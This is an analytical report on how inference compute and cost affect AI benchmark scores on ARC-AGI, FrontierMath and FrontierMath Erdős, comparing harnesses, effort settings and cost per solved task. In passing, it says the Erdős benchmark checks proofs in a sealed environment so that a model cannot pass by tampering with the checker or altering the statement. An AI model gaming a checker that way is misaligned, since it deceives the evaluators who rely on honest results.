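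*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared extra attempts with longer reasoning. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the share of problems solved by 11.7 points on average. Splitting the 10 million tokens across ten attempts, instead of using them in one, raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

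The FrontierMath part used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems and the gain from splitting is a third of one. The problems were also public, and the newer models may have seen them in training. The pattern was similar on two software engineering benchmarks, where splitting the budget gained 3 to 6 points. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, ten attempts in place of one gained 19 points. Splitting helps when a short attempt is long enough to solve the problem, but a FrontierMath problem often needs the whole budget.

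The study's scores also measure coverage, because it counted an attempt as successful if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, even when the model wasn't told which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Raising the token limit doesn't raise the cost proportionally, because many attempts end before reaching it. On FrontierMath, 94% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and 6% ran out of tokens.

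Newer models got more out of the large budgets. On FrontierMath they solved problems that older models never did, and solved them more consistently, but McFadyen and colleagues found no clear drop in tokens used per solved problem. This suggests that a new model saves money mainly by failing less often. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors, which fits Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 had little left to gain.

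Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) finds that the best model at a small token budget may not be the best at a large one. A ranking made at one budget can therefore be wrong for a customer using another.

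### Was o3 brute force?

The o3 result started an argument over whether OpenAI had built a better reasoner or only let the model make more guesses. Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, took the first view: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He pointed out that the GPT models, even when scaled up, had never come near what plain enumeration achieved years before. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning.

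Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that every ARC-AGI task can be solved by combining operations from a small, known set, and that a solver can test each combination on the examples before answering. Massive trial and error will therefore work, and they believe o3 used it. Because most problems outside such puzzles offer no way to test an answer in advance, they conclude that o3's success is weak evidence of general intelligence.

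Chollet's claim, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with his own technical report from the same month, which estimated that GPT-4o could reach 85% with 100 million programs per task. He may have meant only that training a bigger GPT-4 would not have been enough, since the next lines of his post are about training. Nobody has run a search that large, and the ceiling Pourcel and colleagues hit suggests that it might fall short of 85%. The claim holds up well as a practical one, because the search would have cost millions of dollars, compared with $456,000 for o3's larger run at ARC Prize's current price.

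o3's 6-attempt run is the best evidence on Chollet's side, because it scored 75.7%, far above what Greenblatt's system reached with 2,048 GPT-4o programs. The length of o3's attempts doesn't explain the gap, because o3 probably wrote less text in total. It used 335,000 tokens per task, which would be only 164 tokens each if spread over 2,048 programs, barely enough for a short program. o3's tuning on public ARC tasks may explain some of the gap.

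Pfister and Jud could reply that the trial and error happens inside each attempt. If stating and testing a candidate rule takes 500 tokens, an attempt of 55,800 tokens has room for about a hundred rules. Six attempts would then cover about 670, still fewer than Greenblatt's programs and far fewer than an enumeration tries. To succeed with so few, o3 must have been much better at proposing rules worth testing. Their argument is stronger for the 1,024-attempt run, whose extra points came entirely from more attempts by the same model.

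## How the cost of solving ARC-AGI changed from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI took a year to release a product that matched its o3 preview of December 2024. ARC Prize found that the o3 released in April 2025 solved 41% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% for the preview's cheaper run. At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were mostly easy tasks, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. GPT-5 Pro reached 70.2% in October, and GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 90.5% in December.

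### ARC-AGI-1

Most of the costs below come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports the figures for Gemini 3 Flash, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 4.8. The o3 preview's costs are estimates based on o3-pro's price.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
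| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26.80 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | probably under $2.52 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 70.2% | $4.78 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, xhigh effort | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | $0.52 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
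| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

ARC Prize's April 2025 report gives a cost for the released version of o3 only on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.52 per task. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles usually take less reasoning, so o3 probably cost less per task on them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest cost in the table for a score above 87.5%. It costs $0.52, about 8,800 times less than $4,560. The cheapest model above that score in late 2026 almost certainly costs even less. ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives dates and scores but not costs, lists several small models that have passed 87.5% since the end of July 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna at 90.7%, GLM-5.3-Flash at 91.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored exactly 87.5% in August.

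A later model isn't always cheaper. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro had a few months earlier and scored ten points lower. But the last few points were still far cheaper for Opus 4.8 than for o3. Going from low to max effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.5 points and its cost by $1.66 per task, or about $37 for each additional task solved, compared with about $38,400 for each task o3 gained from its extra attempts.

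Ten of the models on ARC Prize's list, from Claude Fable 5 in June to GPT-6.2 in November, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the two people who tried the private tasks. The leading models now differ on this benchmark only in cost.

### The 390-fold claim

When ARC Prize verified GPT-5.2 Pro's score, it announced an efficiency improvement of about 390-fold in one year, which Willison (2025) quoted the same day in *GPT-5.2*. The price per task fell from $4,560 to $11.64, a factor of 392. Whether that drop is a gain in efficiency depends on what determined the two prices.

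GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168 per million output tokens, so its $11.64 per task covers at most 69,000 of them. The o3 preview used 57 million tokens per task. Billed output per task fell at least 820-fold, while the price per million tokens roughly doubled from the $80 that ARC Prize assumed for o3. If OpenAI's pro models make several attempts and charge for only one, computation fell by less than billed output did.

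The o3 price is the weakest part of the comparison. ARC Prize had replaced o1-pro's price with o3-pro's on 10 December 2025, one day before the announcement. With the old price, the improvement would have been about 2,900-fold. With o1's price, which ARC Prize used originally, it would be about 290-fold, and with the $8 that the released o3 cost after June 2025, only 39-fold. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same four prices give improvements from 880-fold to 66,000-fold. Better data on the newer models can't narrow that range, because it comes entirely from uncertainty about what o3 cost.

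GPT-5.2 Pro also solved three more tasks in a hundred than o3 did, so the cost per solved task fell slightly more than the cost per attempted task. It fell 405-fold, from $5,211 to $12.86.

A bigger problem with the 390-fold figure is its baseline, the 1,024-attempt run, in which OpenAI spent most of the money on puzzles that six attempts had already solved. The 6-attempt run cost $26.80 per task, only 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 15 points higher. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same month as GPT-5.2 Pro, beat the 6-attempt run by nine points at 1/158 of the cost. That 158-fold drop is a better guide to how the price of an ordinary good score changed, because the 390-fold figure mostly reflects that nobody needed 1,024 attempts any more.

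Extrapolating from the costs of existing systems would not have predicted this fall in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* fits a curve to ARC-AGI-1 systems in which every tenfold increase in spending adds about 15 points, and concludes that reaching 100% by spending more would be prohibitively expensive. The curve is based on only the ten systems that reported costs, and it ignores differences in their age. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 98.0% at $0.52 per task is far off the curve. The curve may describe fairly well what a buyer gets by spending more in a given month, but it doesn't predict what the next model will cost.

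### ARC-AGI-2

Every commercial model scored under 4% on ARC-AGI-2 when the benchmark came out in March 2025, and the released version of o3 scored 2.9% a month later. The late-2025 figures below come from ARC Prize (2025), which reviewed the first year of progress, except those for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
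| Late 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Early 2026 | Johan Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
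| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Two of the high scores came from outsiders who built search programs on top of commercial models, and each program led for a few months at most. The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, which generates candidate solutions, checks them, feeds the results back to the model and repeats. This raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost 38-fold. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 Pro reached the same score at half the price. Johan Land's solver, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reached 72.9% by generating many candidates and having models judge them. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same for a fourteenth of the cost, and GPT-5.5 had already scored much higher for even less. Failed calls inflated Land's bill, but even on the public tasks, where the solver cost $19.69, it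 was seven times as expensive as Opus 4.8.

ARC Prize set a target of 85% at $0.42 per task for its 2025 competition, and the Grand Prize went unclaimed. The top team, NVARC, trained its system on synthetic puzzles and then on each test puzzle's own examples. It solved 24% of the private tasks at a cost of $0.20 per task. That figure covers only computing time under the contest's limits, with no provider's margin, so it isn't quite comparable with the commercial prices.

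GPT-5.5 reached the target score a few months later, at 4.5 times the target cost, though it was ineligible for the prize because only open-source systems can win. The result fit the prediction in ARC Prize's review that accuracy was now mainly a matter of engineering, while the efficiency gap still needed "science and ideas". The cost may have fallen to the target by September 2026, when Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2%, since Google's earlier Flash model cost only $0.23 per task. But the newer model may have cost more, because a higher score usually takes more reasoning, and ARC Prize's list of scores doesn't include its cost.

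GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 95.0% in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

### Practice on the puzzle format

If developers trained their models on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects, part of the cost moved from the test into training. The developers of some tiny specialised systems disclose how they trained them, which gives an idea of how much of the cost can move this way.

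CompressARC starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and takes about 20 minutes per task on a consumer graphics card. *BDH-CQ* (2026) instead uses a network of 150 million parameters trained in advance on the public ARC training tasks, large collections of artificial puzzles in the same format, and private examples. It solves 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks and takes 0.85 seconds per task on a much faster chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, each task costs $0.0007. By its developers' comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scores 34.2% and costs $0.04 per task, 57 times as much.

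Most of the difference between 20 minutes and under a second comes from work that BDH-CQ did before the test, and the $0.0007 doesn't include the cost of that work. If the training had cost $10,000, for example, spreading that over the 400 test tasks would add $25 to each. Someone could ignore the training cost if they had millions of ARC puzzles to solve, but hardly anyone does.

The same shift could explain part of the fall in commercial prices. Training a general-purpose model serves a huge number of uses, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that training went to grid puzzles. OpenAI had also tuned the o3 preview, the baseline for this comparison, on public ARC tasks. The released o3, without that tuning, scored about 23 points lower at medium effort than the preview did with six attempts, though the two models also differed in other ways. Practice on the format may therefore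 have lowered both the earlier and later costs, perhaps the later ones more.

The foundation made such practice harder in its third benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one. The private games are also deliberately harder than the public ones and different from them.

### ARC-AGI-3

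Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in early 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings of their games and found that the models usually identified what a key did but failed to infer a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it had to rotate the container before dipping it.

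On 1 June, Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%. The test cost about $10,000 for 55 games, or $180 per game, and the model failed almost all of them. Around the same time, ARC Prize found that its instructions had put GPT and Gemini models at a disadvantage. These models had replied with only their next move, so they carried no notes into the next turn. ARC Prize changed the instructions but did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000. Part of the rise in scores after June may therefore come from clearer instructions.

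Scores then rose quickly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and a nearly perfect score for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes that model's result to its logical reasoning and reports that it finished five public games no model had beaten before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and total cost on the 55 semi-private games at every effort setting.

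| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, standard harness | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

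The best run cost $342 per game. Astra scored 99.9%, so it must have finished nearly every game, and the cost per solved game is roughly the same. The top five scores with the Provider Adapter differ by about one game out of 55, which is weak evidence about which setting is best.

Unlike on ARC-AGI-1, the total cost rose from about $10,000 in June to between $17,000 and $50,000 in September. The September figures exceed the $10,000 limit in the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard.

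### Why more thinking made the run cheaper

More reasoning always raises the cost of a grid puzzle, but it can lower the cost of a game. The model rereads its record of the game before every move, which makes each move expensive, and more reasoning can reduce the number of moves it needs.

Extra reasoning can save money if it avoids wasted moves. In the standard harness, as OpenAI described it in July, the record can grow to 175,000 characters, almost all of them in game grids, where each character takes about one token. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a full record costs $1.75 per move, as much as 35,000 tokens of reasoning at $50 per million. Thinking for an extra 5,000 tokens per move costs $0.25, which breaks even if it avoids one move in seven. Discounts for text that the model has read before would lower the cost of a move, so the extra reasoning would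 probably have to avoid more moves than that to break even.

With the Provider Adapter and max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also kept compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, in which "retract10 to2" records a planned change to one of the game's mechanisms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5.

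With the Provider Adapter, cost falls steadily as effort rises, and the max setting is 26% cheaper than no reasoning. The pattern is less regular with the standard harness, where low effort cost about $10,000 less than medium but scored worse than no reasoning. This is possibly because ARC Prize ends an attempt after five times the median human's number of moves, so a run that gets stuck early adds no cost for later levels. A low cost can therefore reflect early failure rather than efficiency.

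### The two harnesses

Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the model's notes and the visible record of the game. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises a long history, using features that OpenAI sells to all its customers.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move under the standard harness, so it had to work out the game again every time. It also lost its oldest moves once the record was full. With both settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize found a smaller saving with Astra. In the 167 cases across all effort levels where Astra solved a game under both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times as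 fast with the Provider Adapter.

The choice of harness made more difference than the effort setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, but 62.7% with the standard harness and max effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

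But TNW's headline goes too far. With the same two settings, Sol solved a much smaller share of the public games than Astra did of the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize made harder. The harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, but most of its lead over Sol must come from the model.

Whether the Provider Adapter is a fair test depends on its purpose. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He accepts that providers will then run under different conditions, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for a record of costs, since a customer would use the cheaper settings too. Comparing costs over time needs more care, because Opus 4.8's $180 per game in June and Astra's $342 in September come from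 different harnesses, and Opus 4.8 solved almost no games.

Other developers have since caught up on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November, and GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% on 17 November. Smaller models score far lower on its games, even when they do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In October, DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash solved 94.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. Small models had made the grid puzzles cheaper to solve, but had not yet done the same for the games.

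## What FrontierMath runs cost, from solved problems to open ones

On 20 December 2024, the day ARC Prize presented o3's ARC-AGI-1 results, OpenAI also announced that o3 had set a record on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. ARC Prize published token counts for its runs, but OpenAI never disclosed how much compute o3 used on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said only that o3 had run in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

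The ARC-AGI runs show how wide a range of costs that phrase could cover. FrontierMath had 180 problems in its November 2024 version. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, the whole test cost about $4,800 if o3 used as many tokens per problem as in its 6-attempt ARC-AGI-1 run, and about $820,000 if it used as many as in its 1,024-attempt run. OpenAI has published nothing that narrows this range.

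Epoch AI tested the released o3 and reported on 18 April 2025 that it solved about 10% of the problems (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for gaps between its scores and OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, it may have used more test-time compute, and it may have tested on the older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems can't explain the whole difference. Ten percent of 290 is 29, and even if all 29 solved problems were in the older set, the released o3 would have scored only about 16% on it. The rest must come from the harness, the compute or the model itself, since OpenAI released a different o3 from the one it showed in December.

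### How a token limit caps the bill

Epoch AI's own tests have a known maximum cost because each problem has a token limit. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised that limit from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens because models were reaching the old one increasingly often.

A problem can cost at most the token limit times the output price, since input tokens are cheaper. For the released o3, at $40 per million output tokens, that was $4 per problem and $1,160 for all 290. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so a problem can cost up to $50 under the newer limit. Since a model has to answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, few problems should cost much more than $33.

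Spending limits lower scores. Models solved more of the problems when McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit tenfold. Epoch AI's percentages therefore show what a model can do for a few dollars per problem, while OpenAI's 25.2% is o3's score at an unknown price.

### Reaching 27% with fewer tokens

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, achieved nearly the same score at low effort with about 5 million.

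Epoch AI calls this a roughly threefold saving but doesn't give the prices it used. The table assumes OpenAI's list prices are $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, and that each model attempted 290 problems.

| | o4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.2, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 43 million | 5 million |
| Output price per million | $4.40 | $14 |
| Total cost | $189 | $70 |
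| Output tokens per problem | 148,000 | 17,000 |
| Cost per problem | $0.65 | $0.24 |
| Cost per solved problem | $2.42 | $0.89 |

GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each cost 3.2 times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor of 2.7, which fits Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5.2 Pro followed the same pattern on ARC-AGI-1. Comparing only prices per token would wrongly suggest that solving the math problems had become more expensive.

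These totals leave out input tokens, which would add to both. The o4-mini run averaged 148,000 tokens per problem, more than the 100,000 that Epoch AI allowed in April 2025, when the model came out, so the run probably took place after the limit rose. Another model may have reached 27% in December for less than GPT-5.2 did, in which case the lowest available cost fell by more than a factor of three.

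### The June 2026 correction

The 27% in that comparison is a score on the first version of FrontierMath, which had errors in 42% of its problems (147 of 350). On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

Some of the errors were already known. In January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in its grading program for one Tier 4 problem. After regrading, it gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem and one of the public sample problems had mistakes in their statements, and several models had correctly answered the sample problem as printed. A model can solve such a problem correctly and still get no credit.

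Older percentages are therefore mostly too low, though it is hard to say by how much. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and about 72.5% after it, and says the ranking of models stayed much the same. That is a rise from 17 of 48 problems to about 30 of 41. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all of them for the corrections alone to explain the rise. Chance or different settings in the new run probably explain some of it.

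The correction also weakens the evidence that more attempts had stopped helping, because a model can't be marked correct on a problem whose answer key is wrong, however many times it tries. In October 2025, 125 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 remained unsolved by any model Epoch AI had tested, including GPT-5 with its 32 runs. The correction later changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If many of the unsolved problems were among them, errors in the benchmark caused part of the apparent ceiling. GPT-5's runs also predate the tenfold increase in the token limit, so the old limit may have cut some of them short.

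The threefold saving is more reliable than the scores because both models faced the same faulty problems. On the corrected test, each would probably solve more than 27%, which would lower the cost per solved problem for both and should leave the ratio about the same. Scores from before June 2026 are not comparable with scores from after it.

### Tier 4 at 97.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the tier's 43 problems private, so the score corresponds to 40 of 41. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 87.8%, or 36 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Eleven months earlier GPT-5 Pro had solved 6 of 48 in a single run, though on the uncorrected problems.

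OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark can't explain the result. In October 2025 Epoch AI was withholding 20 of the 48 private problems from the company. The correction removed seven problems from the private set, so at least 13 of those 20 remain. If OpenAI's access hasn't changed since, Astra solved at least 12 problems that its developer had never seen.

OpenAI didn't publish the cost of the run. It reports the best score from any effort setting, and it ran some tests in its own research environment, where Epoch AI's token limit may not have applied. If the limit did apply, the 41 problems cost at most $2,050 at list price, or $51 per solved problem. The actual cost was probably well below that, because easier problems take far fewer tokens than the limit allows.

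Only one Tier 4 problem remains unsolved, so the tier is now useful for comparing what newer models cost to run but not how capable they are. Measuring the abilities of the strongest models now requires problems that nobody has solved.

Epoch AI already had one such collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. A model must produce a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each model gets four attempts at each problem and may write up to a million tokens per attempt. At Astra's price, the output costs at most $200 for one problem and $10,000 for all 50. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so some of that money would go to problems no model can solve. Epoch AI has to guess because the program can't confirm that no valid object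 exists.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to whole fields, while others attracted almost no attention. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of 1,217 of these problems, and 652 were unsolved in August 2026. For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the release.

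The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This removes most doubt about whether a solution is right. A false conjecture is still a fair task, since the model can disprove it.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model gets one attempt per conjecture and can use up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. A tool shows how much time and money it has left. Submitted proofs are checked in a separate, sealed environment, so the model can't pass by tampering with the checker or changing the statement it was asked to prove.

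Epoch AI tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of GPT-6 Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four models solved none.

Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the problem concerns how many colours the points need so that joined points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph might need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few lines would make every finite piece of it two-colourable. Astra showed that three colours are enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

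Astra solved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The problem concerns the primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of n different whole numbers. Astra proved that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than the logarithm of n.

Sixty-eight attempts at $300 each cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom call this modest for an important open problem. The two successful attempts together cost only $465, so nearly all of the money went to failed attempts, but nobody could have known beforehand which two conjectures to try.

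Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which also writes its proofs in Lean, solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. If that is the cost of each problem attempted, and it was about $300, then the whole effort cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution with the failures included. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the nine results fully settled only four of Erdős's numbered problems, which would make it about $26,000 for each. Google took every problem that volunteers had already written in Lean, without choosing for difficulty, so its problems were probably easier on average than Bloom's.

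Proving a result in Lean costs more than proving it on paper. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page argument. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Part of the $300 on FrontierMath Erdős pays for writing the proof in Lean so that it can be checked, and a model might find a correct proof but run out of money before it could formalize it. A 3% score may therefore understate what the model can prove on paper.

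### A budget set at the wrong price

Astra had no public price when Epoch AI tested it, so the test harness calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. OpenAI later set Astra's prices about twice as high. At those prices, an attempt that stopped at the $300 limit had used $545 to $572 worth of tokens.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt at the true prices and counted a conjecture as solved only if the solution had cost $300 or less. Astra had also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but this result was removed because its true cost was $405. Astra therefore scored two out of 68, whereas the same tokens and proofs would have scored three at Sol's rates.

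The correction can't fully reproduce a run with the right budget. When Astra had spent $300 at true prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and it paced its work accordingly. If the tool had shown the true balance, Astra might have started writing its proofs earlier and finished another one in time, or it might have given up a line of work that eventually succeeded. Epoch AI accepted the uncertainty because it would otherwise have had to discard the run.

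The benchmark's $20,000 is also less than the value of the tokens Astra used. Sixty-five failed attempts at $545 to $572 each, plus the three successes, come to between $36,000 and $38,000, or a little over $12,000 per solved problem. Doubling the budget produced one more solution at about the same cost per solution, although one extra success is too little to establish a trend.

### What the further attempts cost

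Epoch AI made additional attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent's setup. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they show how much the cost of a solution varies. The table includes the benchmark run but leaves out seven of the unsolved conjectures, for which Epoch AI gives no count of attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
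|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | still open | 0 of 172 | none | none |

Problem 1 is the oldest, dating from 1931. No two different selections from the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n whole numbers with this property, the largest member is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

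Computation for the five solved problems cost more than $220,000, an average of over $44,000 each. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two of the solutions. The remaining $200,000 produced the other three, at about $67,000 each, although Astra had already solved one of them, problem 1, when it went over the limit in the benchmark run.

The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566, about 2% of the total. Almost all the rest went on attempts that ended without a proof. In o3's 1,024-attempt run on ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, three quarters of the extra money went on puzzles that o3 could already solve. The solver had no way to confirm that a puzzle answer was correct, so it had to keep going. Lean can check a proof, so a customer who only wants the answer can stop at the first success. Epoch AI repeated the solved problems only to see how much the results varied.

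The cost of a successful run varied a lot, even on the same problem. The same model's solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, and the two successes on problem 1 differed in cost by more than a factor of three. Four of the 14 successes cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit, and problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts. A single attempt capped at $300 could easily have missed a problem that the model was able to solve.

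Some of the 56 open problems may be in the same position. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time, and the 56 problems received an average of about three attempts each. But if many of them had been that easy, Astra would have solved more than five in total. Most of the remaining problems probably need either a much larger budget or a better model.

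Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions, and the three extra solutions support this. It is harder to tell how quickly the returns shrink, because budgets and setups differed between attempts and the table omits some attempts that ended early because of technical failures. Epoch AI suggests a systematic study that would vary the money per attempt and the number of attempts, and count the solutions each time.

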